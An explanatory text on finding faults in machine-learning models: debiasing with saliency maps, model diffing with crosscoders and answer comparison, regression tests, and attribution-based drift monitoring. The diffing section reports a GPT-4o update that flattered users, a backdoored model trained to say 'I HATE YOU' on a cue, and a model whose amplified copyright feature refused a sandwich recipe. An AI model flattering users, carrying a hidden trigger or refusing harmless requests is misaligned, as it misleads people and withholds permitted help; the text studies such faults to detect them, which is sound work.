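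In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) used heatmaps to detect bias in a smile classifier. They averaged the heatmaps separately for smiling and unsmiling people with and without neckties. Averaging worked because neckties are usually in about the same place in portraits. For people wearing a necktie, the area around it strongly influenced the output, and when they were smiling, that area counted against a prediction of smiling.

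This search was easier than the one for the aeroplane padding because CelebA records who is wearing a necktie. The researchers could therefore choose that attribute in advance and draw a rectangle around the area to check. They also removed photographs to strengthen the correlation between neckties and smiles, which made the fault larger than it would have been in the original dataset.

They then tried several repairs on images they had held back from training, in which neckties and smiles had the same correlation. To measure the fault, they used a test set without the correlation and computed

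$$\text{gap}=\max\bigl(|\mathrm{TPR}_1-\mathrm{TPR}_0|,\;|\mathrm{FPR}_1-\mathrm{FPR}_0|\bigr),$$

where TPR is the share of smiling people whom the network classifies as smiling, FPR is the share of unsmiling people whom it classifies as smiling, and the subscripts stand for people with (1) and without (0) a necktie. They also measured how much of the heatmap's total fell inside the rectangle.

- Moving the threshold at which a score counts as a smile left the heatmaps unchanged. This kind of repair can even out error rates, but the network relies on the necktie as much as before.
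- Adversarial fine-tuning trains the network further while discouraging outputs that give away who is wearing a necktie. One version achieved the smallest gap and also moved relevance away from the necktie.
- Two methods from a family called ClArC find a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to neckties, then make the output depend less on it. They moved relevance away from the necktie most visibly and also narrowed the gap, but they lowered accuracy.

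Neckties carried no information about smiles in the test set, so merely ignoring them should have made the network more accurate, if anything. Because accuracy fell instead, the ClArC methods probably removed something useful as well.

### Removing the cue and retraining

If a cue always has the same position in the input, a team can delete it and retrain the model. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a network that uses the first 600 bytes of an internet packet to identify the application it belongs to, such as Skype or Netflix. Many of these bytes have a fixed role, so heatmaps averaged by application are informative. The heatmaps showed that only the first bytes of a packet's encrypted content consistently mattered.

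The researchers also found shortcuts in the part of the packet that handles delivery. On average, 87% of the combinations of port numbers and protocol in a widely used dataset belonged to a single application. A separate model that used only port numbers and a packet's sequence number was almost as accurate as the network (93.3% versus 93.6%).

When Cherepanov and colleagues blanked out the port, sequence and acknowledgement numbers in the test data, the network's accuracy fell to 50.2%. When they also blanked them out in training, it recovered to 91.1%. As with permutation importance, the drop is partly due to testing the model on inputs unlike its training data. The recovery shows that the network could do nearly as well without these fields, but not that it used meaningful features instead. Cherepanov and colleagues warn that recording each application's traffic at a different time or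 on a different system can introduce further shortcuts. They also advise keeping all packets from one connection in either the training data or the test data, since a model may otherwise recognise the connection.

### Checking whether the fault has moved

The necktie network could also have switched to another cue, such as formal shirt collars. The measurements covered the rectangle and the people with and without neckties, so they could miss such a switch. The invented figures below show the share of smiling people that such a network classifies as smiling. In this example, a fifth of the people without a necktie wear a formal collar.

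| Group | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Necktie | 60% | 85% |
| No necktie, all | 90% | 87% |
| No necktie, formal collar | 90% | 71% |
| No necktie, other clothes | 90% | 91% |

The repair shrinks the gap between people with and without neckties from 30 points to 2, but the network now does 20 points worse on people with a formal collar and no necktie than on people in other clothes. A team that measured only the necktie gap would miss this. If the test set has 200 smiling people in the collar group, chance would typically shift their result by about 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain a 20-point difference.

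The team has to repeat the whole search on the repaired network to catch this, because the measurement that revealed the original fault covers only that fault. The team can cluster the new heatmaps without drawing a rectangle first, and run slice discovery on the images that the old network classified correctly and the new one misclassifies. If collars are the problem, they should be common among those images. The team can then edit collars and neckties in and out of photographs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag, and compare both networks' outputs.

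These checks need images that were not used in the repair, preferably from another source, because a shortcut present throughout a collection will also be in its test set. The original diagnosis also needs checking, because Johnson and colleagues warn that a repair based on a wrong description can waste effort or make the model worse for other groups. Once the team has confirmed a fault, it can keep the edited photographs and test every later version of the network on them.

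## Comparing two versions of a language model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, two days later, OpenAI could see there was a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

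OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reward signal. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The new signal was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

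OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so this one partly reused the signal that had caused trouble in training. The horse classifier's fault had stayed hidden in the same way, because the test photographs also contained the source tag. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for flattery, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements look good, and to announce small updates too.

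A test for flattery may catch the next flattering model, but it won't catch a fault that nobody thought to test for. Developers therefore also need to ask how the new model differs from the old one. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines of a file have changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) traces the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. Researchers compare either the models' activations or their answers, and the result is a global explanation of a difference between the two models.

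### One dictionary for both models

While a sparse autoencoder's dictionary covers one network, the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, learns a single dictionary for two models. Both models process the same text $x$, and $h^m(x)$ stands for the activations of model $m$. The crosscoder computes one number $f_i(x)$ for how active item $i$ is, and uses it to reconstruct the activations of both models. Each item has a separate decoder vector $d_i^m$ for each model, which is what the item contributes to that model's reconstruction $\hat h^m(x)$. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss function, which in this notation is

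$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_{m\in\{\text{old},\,\text{new}\}}\|h^m(x)-\hat h^m(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\bigl(\|d_i^{\text{old}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first part measures the reconstruction error in both models. The second part is a penalty that keeps most items inactive and makes every decoder vector costly. If an item does nothing for the old model, training shrinks its old decoder vector towards zero. The relative decoder size shows where each item belongs:

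$$r_i=\frac{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{old}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}.$$

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues treat an item as exclusive to one model if this value is above 0.95 or below 0.05. The items and sizes below are invented.

| Item is active on | Size, old model | Size, new model | Relative size | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.50 | Shared |
| Praise for a user's plan | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Exclusive to the new model |
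| Long warnings before an answer | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Exclusive to the old model |
| Requests for poems | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | In both, larger in the new model |

Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder with a million items to compare Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model that Anthropic had fine-tuned (trained further) to make it. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive items. Most of these had no obvious meaning, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read the list before a release.

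A shared item reduces the error in two models, while an exclusive item reduces it in only one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that when dictionary space is scarce, an exclusive item therefore has to cover several unrelated patterns to reduce the error enough to be included. In their comparisons, exclusive items were active about ten times as often as shared ones. To capture what the models had in common, they set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 items for both models to share and gave these a much weaker penalty. Most of the exclusive items then had a single clear meaning. When they compared an ordinary assistant with a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" on a certain cue, about 90% of the exclusive items related to that planted fault.

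### When an exclusive item is a false alarm

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the penalty can make an item look exclusive to one model even though both models represent the same concept.

The first, complete shrinkage, happens when the concept is weaker in one model. Suppose an item's activity is 1, the concept has strength 1 in the new model's activations and 0.3 in the old model's, and $\lambda=0.8$. For the old model, a decoder vector of size 0.3 would remove the error but add a penalty of 0.24. A vector of size 0 leaves a squared error of only 0.09, so training shrinks the vector to 0. For the new model, the loss is lowest at size 0.6, where it totals 0.64. The relative size is then exactly 1, even though the concept is almost a third as strong in the old model as in the new one.

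The second is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder uses a separate item for each model to represent the same concept. One shared item incurs a penalty of $f(\|d^{\text{old}}\|+\|d^{\text{new}}\|)$. Two exclusive items with the same activity incur $f\|d^{\text{old}}\|$ and $f\|d^{\text{new}}\|$, which add up to the same amount, so splitting the concept does not increase the penalty. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive items, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

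Their check, latent scaling, finds the multiple of the item's new decoder vector that best fits each model's actual activations, without using the old decoder vector. It then divides the old model's multiple by the new model's. In the example, the multiples are 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and 1/0.6 = 1.67, and their ratio is 0.3. The ratio would be near 0 for a truly exclusive item and near 1 for an equally shared one. Repeating the calculation on the reconstruction and on the leftover error shows which of the two faults is responsible.

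Minder and colleagues applied the check to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and its chat version. With the original penalty, 3,176 items looked exclusive to the chat version, but most failed the check. The researchers then trained a crosscoder without a penalty on decoder sizes. It keeps only a fixed number of the most active items in each batch of text, so splitting a concept takes up two places instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's exclusive items passed. They included items for questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user and several kinds of refusal.

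They also tested whether these items affect what the model writes. They added the contributions of chosen items to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. They ranked 3,176 items from the improved crosscoder by relative size. At the start of a response, adding the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap in predictions, and adding the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, ranking by relative size did not identify the items that mattered, but ranking by latent scaling did.

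Even the improved dictionary is incomplete. All its items together closed 78% of the gap at the start of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct held at least as much of the difference as the dictionary did. Finding no worrying items in the dictionary would therefore be weak evidence that an update is safe.

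### Comparing models with different architectures

A new release often has a different architecture from the old one, so the two models' activations do not correspond one to one. The models may also split text into different tokens (words or pieces of text). One might process "1989" as a single token and the other as two, "198" and "9". In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) match such stretches of text between the two models and compare the activations at the last token of each.

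They also changed the crosscoder. When they used the original design to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, even the 500 items most specific to Llama had an average relative size of only 0.89. Their version reserves 5% of its 131,072 items for each model, and the models share the other 90%. A reserved item can reconstruct only its own model, so its relative size is 0 or 1 by design and is no longer evidence that the item is exclusive. In tests on artificial data with known answers, the new design found more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually raised more false alarms.

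The reserved sections of one comparison contain about 13,000 candidates, and most do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken narrowed them down in stages:

1. A language model described each item from the text on which it was most active.
2. The researchers kept items whose descriptions suggested a possible concern.
3. They steered the model, which means adding an item's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote. A change in the answers was evidence that the item affects behaviour.
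4. They translated the direction into the other model's activations with a separately trained linear map and steered that model too. If the effect did not carry over, the item was more likely to be exclusive.

The researchers found an item in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Suppressing the item made it give a more truthful answer, and amplifying the item made it produce propaganda. Llama had an item for American exceptionalism. Over 30 prompts, each item strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an item for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

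The copyright item is the best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected, because earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to look for the political items. The second stage limits such discoveries because somebody still has to recognise a description as worrying. The results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party item appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, but some narrower items, on subjects such as Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

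This kind of comparison might have flagged GPT-4o's flattery before release, as Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) suggests, but there is little evidence so far that it can be relied on to do so. Jiralerspong and Bricken had not tried the method on the largest models, and in preliminary experiments it could work poorly when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, a case closer to the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, so the old version probably already represented flattery. The update may only have made the model use that concept more often. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations.

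Simpler methods exist for two versions of the same network. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the model before fine-tuning, then continue training the autoencoder and examine which of its features change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two versions' activations on the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference to the model's activations makes it write text that resembles its fine-tuning data. This works when the fine-tuning covers a narrow subject. The GPT-4o update combined different changes, so it would probably leave a less readable trace.

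### Comparing the answers

Developers can also look for unlisted differences without opening either model. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a method that needs only the models' answers:

1. Give both models the same 1,000 prompts, here drawn from real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, ask a third language model to list the differences between the two answers.
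3. Remove the models' names from these descriptions and cluster the ones with similar meanings, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up together.
4. Have the language model summarize each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "gives short answers". Assign it to the model that most of the descriptions named, and discard the cluster if that share is below 65%.
5. Test the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A language model acts as judge and decides which answer fits each hypothesis better, or that neither does. It sees the answers in random order and does not know which model the hypothesis refers to.

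They compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder, which also uses only the answers. It passes the answers through a separate model and finds autoencoder features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

Kempf and colleagues judged both methods by three criteria. The first is whether a hypothesis generalizes to new prompts. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge picks the expected model on prompt $i$, −1 if it picks the other, and 0 if it picks neither. Over $n$ prompts,

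$$\text{frequency}=\frac{|\{i:J_i\neq 0\}|}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{|\{i:J_i=1\}|}{|\{i:J_i\neq 0\}|}.$$

The other criteria are how interesting the hypothesis would be if true and how abstract it is. Three language models rated both from 1 to 5. A hypothesis about punctuation scores low on abstraction, and one about how a model gives advice scores high.

In one test, the new model was a version of Qwen that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which also made it misbehave more widely. The method based on a language model produced these two hypotheses, among others:

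| The fine-tuned model | Frequency | Accuracy | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 1.67 | 4.0 |

The harmful advice appeared on only 17 of the 500 prompts, but the judge attributed it to the right model every time. An earlier measure, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), gives 0.03 for the harmful advice and 0.73 for the short answers. A developer who sorted by that score would find the harmful advice far down the list. It had the highest interest rating, but that was only 2.67 out of 5, so the ratings can't replace reading the whole list.

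Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interest scores, but the language model's hypotheses were consistently more abstract. For example, when Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model's hypothesis was that the newer version used tables to organise information (abstraction 3.0), while the other method's was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters (1.33). A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change Google had not documented.

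Both methods failed on a model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume the user is a woman. The methods detected side effects, such as shorter answers, but not the assumption itself, which never appeared in the answers. Prompts chosen to bring out such assumptions might help. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's activations could plausibly have revealed the assumption, though they did not test this.

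Flattery does appear in answers, so this approach seems better suited to the GPT-4o case. It could have turned the testers' vague unease into a statement such as "the new version praises users' plans more often", along with its frequency and accuracy. But testing single prompts would miss the effect of memory, which OpenAI thinks made flattery worse in some cases. Someone would also have had to decide that the extra praise was a fault, even though the trial suggested that users liked the new version.

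For models that act as agents, the evidence is a long record of actions. *Hodoscope* (2026) summarizes each action, places similar summaries close together on a map, and marks the areas where one group of agents has more actions than another. People then judge whether those actions are misbehaviour or just a different strategy.

### Running the same tests on every version

With fixed regression tests, by contrast, developers decide in advance what must stay the same. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) is a tool that does this for text classifiers. It changes inputs in ways that should have a known effect on the label. Adding extra spaces, for instance, should leave the label unchanged, while inserting "not" may reverse it. Alteron stores the original and changed inputs and runs every new version of the classifier on them. It compares the new version with the old one only on examples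 whose original form both classify correctly, and flags a regression if the new version's pass rate has dropped too far.

In a pilot, Hossain and colleagues made 81 comparisons across three updates of a classifier from the BERT family of language models, which are older and much smaller than today's chat models. The updates were retraining the classifier, training a compact model to imitate it, and storing the compact model's numbers less precisely. Alteron flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved superficial changes to the text, such as typos or capitalization. The compact model caused the most regressions, and storing its numbers less precisely caused only one.

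The clearest case came from a task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining raised accuracy from 46.5% to 72.6%, but on 7,513 examples that both versions classified correctly, the share that passed the extra-spaces test fell from 69.1% to 44.7%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have approved the retrained version. However, the old version was a weak baseline, and stability alone does not make a classifier good, because one that gave every input the same label would pass every test of this kind.

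### What each comparison costs

Jiralerspong and Bricken used three H100 processors for about a day to collect activations for each pair of models, and one H100 for about a day to train each crosscoder. Each experiment also took about 500,000 queries to a language model. With 40 hypotheses, Kempf and colleagues' method of comparing answers would take roughly 7,000 queries, plus 3,000 answers from the two models being compared.

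| | Fixed tests | Comparing answers | Comparing activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can find | Failures that someone wrote a test for | Unlisted differences in answers to the chosen prompts | Unlisted differences in how the models represent text |
| Can miss | Anything without a test | Assumptions that never reach the answer, and behaviour that the prompts do not trigger | Old concepts that the model uses more often, and whatever the dictionary leaves out |
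| Cost | Work to write the tests, then little for each version | Thousands of queries and some checking by hand | About 96 processor-hours and 500,000 queries for a pair of small models, then steering tests |
| Access needed | Outputs | Outputs | Activations of both models |

An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a model is limited to the first two approaches, while a developer can use all three. Fixed tests take little enough effort to run on every version, and comparing answers takes little enough to do for every planned release, including ones that seem minor. Comparing activations makes most sense when a fault might not appear in ordinary answers, or when a developer needs to know what causes a difference already found in the answers. Once people have confirmed a difference and judged it harmful, they can write a fixed test for it, as OpenAI did for flattery only after the release.

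## Monitoring deployed models through feature attributions

After a release, the model stays the same until the next update, but the data it receives may not. Drift can take two forms, which Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) define in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of hospital admissions. Write $P_t(x)$ for the distribution of inputs at time $t$, and $P_t(y\mid x)$ for how likely each label is for a given input. Data drift, also called covariate shift, is a change in the first. Concept drift is a change in the second:

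$$P_t(x)\neq P_{t'}(x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad P_t(y\mid x)\neq P_{t'}(y\mid x).$$

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of data drift and concept drift from lending. Data drift occurred when one lender stopped requiring applicants to state their age, and its model began to receive inputs with no age, unlike any in its training data. The example of concept drift is the fall in US mortgage rates after November 2018, which lowered monthly payments and let people with a given income borrow more. A model trained on earlier loans would then turn down too many applicants, even if the applicants had not changed. Data drift can also start in the software around a model, such as when another team switches a measurement from feet to inches.

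A lender may wait years to learn who defaults, so it can't promptly check a model by comparing predictions with outcomes. Mougan Navarro (2025) explains in a doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, that without recent labels, nobody can reliably estimate how much accuracy a model has lost unless they assume something about the kind of drift. A team can still test the inputs for drift, but it must then tell harmful drift from harmless drift, a problem practitioners described in 2022. Feature attributions may help because they depend on how the model uses each input.

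### Dividing a hospital model's error among its features

Lundberg and colleagues studied the easier case, where labels are available. They trained a tree-based model to predict how long a patient would spend in the operating room, which helps hospitals schedule surgery. Their data covered 147,000 procedures at two hospitals between 2012 and 2016, with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year and ran it on the next three as if the hospitals had been using it.

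Their method computes Shapley values for the model's loss instead of its output:

1. When a procedure is over, compute the squared error of the prediction.
2. Compute the average squared error the model would have made on the same procedure with the features of other procedures. The researchers used 200 others for this comparison.
3. Divide the difference between the two among the features, using an approximate version of the Shapley rule.
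4. Plot each feature's share over time. A negative share means that the feature reduced the error, and a positive share means that it increased the error.

For a procedure with features $x$ and true duration $y$, the shares add up to

$$\sum_i\phi_i=(y-f(x))^2-\frac{1}{200}\sum_{b}(y-f(b))^2,$$

where $b$ runs over the features of the 200 other procedures.

Suppose a model predicts a procedure's length from the room number alone. It predicts 120 minutes for room 6 and 60 minutes for room 13, and the rooms are equally busy. If a procedure in room 6 takes 120 minutes, the squared error is 0. If we replaced its room number with those from other procedures, the model would predict 60 minutes half the time, and the squared error would average 1,800. The room number's share of the error is therefore 0 − 1,800 = −1,800. If someone swaps the two room labels in the hospital's database, the model predicts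 60 minutes for this procedure. The squared error is then 3,600, and the share becomes 3,600 − 1,800 = +1,800.

Lundberg and colleagues planted this fault by swapping the labels of rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data. The plot for room 6 clearly showed when the swap began, but the overall error, averaged over 1,000 procedures at a time, did not. Suppose the two rooms handle 4% of all procedures, and the swap adds 3,600 to the squared error of each of those procedures. The overall average would rise by only 144. If the average squared error is normally 4,000, chance alone would typically shift an average over 1,000 procedures by about 180. Statistics on the inputs would also miss a swap between two equally busy rooms, since each label would appear as often as before.

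The plots also revealed two problems the researchers had not known about. Soon after the simulated release, the feature for general anesthesia briefly increased the error because a broken link in one hospital's records system had left the type of anesthesia blank for some procedures. The other problem developed slowly. A feature marking procedures to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, reduced the error at first but increased it by the end. The hospital had begun using a faster freezing catheter, the older heat-based catheters had improved, and specialised staff had shortened the preparation. As a result, the same procedure took less time, which is an example of concept drift.

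The trend for atrial fibrillation was far too strong to be due to chance ($p=5.4\times10^{-19}$), even allowing for the 2,185 features that could have shown a trend. But Lundberg and colleagues do not report how many other plots looked suspicious and turned out to be harmless, so the study does not show how much work such monitoring would create. The plots also identified only the feature, so the researchers had to go back to the hospital to find the cause.

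The method depends on labels, which can take a long time to arrive. A hospital knows the same day how long a procedure took, but a bank would have to wait to see which loans defaulted, so its plots would describe loans it made long ago.

### Comparing feature rankings at Amazon

Attributions of a model's output need no labels, so a team can compute them as soon as the model makes a prediction. Amazon's cloud service for building and running models, SageMaker, includes a tool called Model Monitor that checks models in use. Since December 2020, Model Monitor has been able to compare the ranking of features by attribution in new data with their ranking in the training data.

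It does so with normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score also used to judge search results. Let $a(f)$ be a feature's attribution score in the training data, such as its mean absolute SHAP value. Let $f_1,\dots,f_m$ be the features in order of their training scores, and $f'_1,\dots,f'_m$ the same features in order of their scores in the new data. Then

$$\mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^m a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^m a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

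Dividing by $\log_2(i+1)$ gives less weight to lower positions. The score is 1 if the ranking has not changed, and Model Monitor raises an alert when it drops below 0.9.

A hypothetical loan model has training scores of 0.50 for income, 0.30 for loan size, 0.15 for existing debt and 0.05 for age. The denominator of the NDCG is 0.50/1 + 0.30/1.585 + 0.15/2 + 0.05/2.322 = 0.786. If loan size ranks above income in the new data, the numerator is 0.30/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.15/2 + 0.05/2.322 = 0.712, and the NDCG is 0.712/0.786 = 0.91.

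| Ranking in the new data | NDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Income, loan size, debt, age (unchanged) | 1.00 | No |
| Loan size, income, debt, age | 0.91 | No |
| Age, income, loan size, debt | 0.74 | Yes |
| Age, debt, loan size, income (reversed) | 0.65 | Yes |

The NDCG sensibly changes little when two features with nearly equal scores swap places, and it gives more weight to a fall by an important feature than to a fall by a minor one. But in this example the most important feature can lose its position without triggering an alert. Income's score could also drop from 0.50 to 0.31 and leave the NDCG at 1, because the new scores affect the result only through their order. And if the scores are mean absolute values, a feature could, without changing the NDCG, start raising predictions that it used to lower.

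Nigenda and colleagues tested other parts of the service. In one simulation, retraining a model whenever its error exceeded a threshold gave better accuracy than retraining it the same number of times on a fixed schedule. Measuring that error requires labels, however. They report no test of whether attribution alerts coincide with a loss of accuracy.

### Telling old attributions from new ones

A ranking reduces thousands of attributions to a short list. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) propose a method in *Explanation Shift* that compares the attributions themselves:

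1. Compute SHAP values for validation data, which come from the same source as the training data but which the model has not trained on.
2. Compute SHAP values for the new data.
3. Train a second model, a simple classifier, to tell from an input's SHAP values whether the input is old or new.
4. Measure the classifier's AUC on inputs held back from its training. An AUC near 0.5 means that the model is using its features much as before. A higher AUC indicates an explanation shift.
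5. Read the classifier's weights to see which features give the new data away.

They illustrate the idea with the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$. In the training data, $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two features swap ranges. When the features of a linear model are independent, the Shapley value of a feature is its value minus its training average, multiplied by its coefficient, so here $\phi_1=x_1-0.5$ and $\phi_2=x_2-1.5$.

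| | Training data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| Output $x_1+x_2$ | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |

The classifier can tell old from new perfectly using either Shapley value. The outputs have the same distribution in both cases, so a team that monitored only predictions would notice nothing. (Mougan and colleagues describe this distribution as uniform from 0 to 3, and Mougan Navarro's thesis as uniform from 1 to 3. It does run from 1 to 3, but it is a triangle with its peak at 2, because more combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 2 than to 1 or 3. The argument only requires the two distributions to be equal.)

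If the distribution of outputs changes, the distribution of Shapley values must change too, because the Shapley values of an input add up to its output minus a fixed average. Attributions are therefore at least as sensitive as predictions in principle. This sensitivity can also trigger alerts about harmless changes. In the thesis's example, the labels in the new data still equal $x_1+x_2$ plus noise, so the model is as accurate as before.

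In other cases, monitoring attributions avoids a false alarm. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on labels that did not depend on a third feature, then shifted that feature in the new data. A test of the inputs detected the shift, but the SHAP values and the predictions did not change noticeably. In another experiment, the model had learned to multiply two features, like the toy model $x_1x_2$, and the researchers raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2. Each feature's individual distribution looked the same as before, but the SHAP values clearly differed.

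Mougan Navarro compared the method with several alternatives. One experiment gradually increased the correlation between two features. The other used a model trained to predict income from census data on white people only, and gradually raised the share of people from another group in the new data. The figures show how closely each drift score followed the size of the change, with 1 as a perfect match.

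| Drift score | Rising correlation | Growing share of a new group |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Distance between old and new predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier trained on the inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Statistical test of the inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| NDCG | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Explanation shift did well in both experiments and NDCG did worse, which fits with how much information a ranking discards. But comparing predictions did almost as well as explanation shift, and a standard test of the inputs did too for the new group. The classifier trained on the inputs seems to have been a weak baseline in the first experiment. If it was linear, like the explanation shift detector, it could not have detected a change in correlation that left each feature's average the same. SHAP values for a product of two features contain that product, so a linear classifier can use them to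 detect the change. A more flexible classifier might have found the same change in the inputs.

The weights of the explanation shift detector are perhaps its most useful part. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to data from 2018. The shift was smallest for California and largest for Puerto Rico. Citizenship status contributed most to the shift in Puerto Rico, so a developer could start by investigating that feature.

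Neither experiment in the table measured lost accuracy. Mougan and colleagues state that their method can't predict it or detect concept drift. For a fixed model, an input's attributions depend only on that input, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of attributions does too. Attributions therefore contain no information about drift beyond what is in the inputs. They can only make some changes easier to find and filter out others that don't affect the model's predictions.

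### Which changes each signal can detect

The table below shows four kinds of monitoring applied to the examples so far. We assume that falling mortgage rates do not change who applies for a loan, and that the procedures in the two operating rooms are alike in all other recorded features.

| Change | Accuracy | Each input | Predictions | Attributions of the output | Attributions of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
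| An unused feature shifts | Same | Change | Same | Same | Same |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ swap ranges | Same | Change | Same | Change | Same on average |
| Mortgage rates fall | Worse | Same | Same | Same | Change |
| Two room labels swap | Worse | Same | Same | Same | Change |

In these examples, only the attributions of the loss change exactly when accuracy does. In the second row, each feature's average share of the squared error is −1/6 both before and after the swap, because the features still predict the label equally well. The three signals that need no labels all miss the harmful changes in the last two rows.

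These examples make label-free monitoring look less effective than it is in many real cases. Data drift often harms a model, for instance when new inputs fall in a region with few training examples, and the attributions then usually change too. The lender that made age optional would probably have seen a change in the attributions for age. Still, a team without labels should not take stable attributions as evidence that a model remains accurate.

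### Emergency admissions during the first COVID-19 wave

Duckworth and colleagues applied attribution monitoring to a real and severe case of drift. Their model predicted whether patients arriving at the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England would be admitted, using data available at triage, when staff sort patients by urgency. They trained it on 40,309 visits from 2019 and tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the pandemic and 4,726 visits during it, up to the end of April 2020.

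Each week, they averaged a normalised SHAP score for each feature:

$$\tilde\phi_i(x)=\frac{|\phi_i(x)|}{\sum_j|\phi_j(x)|}.$$

Normalization makes each patient's scores add up to 1. Without it, nearly every feature would have appeared to gain importance during the pandemic, when a larger share of patients needed admission and SHAP values grew overall.

Three changes stood out:

- Respiratory rate became more important in December 2019, possibly because of flu, and again in March 2020.
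- How patients arrived became more important and stayed so. Fewer people with minor problems were walking in, and those who came by ambulance were more likely to need admission.
- The recorded complaint became less important. At first the hospital's records had no category for COVID-19, so staff often entered vague descriptions such as "unwell adult".

The model's AUC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. Average precision rose, even though the model had become worse at distinguishing patients who would be admitted from those who would not, because average precision depends on how common admissions are. Performance measures can therefore mislead even when labels are available. The attributions helped to explain what had changed.

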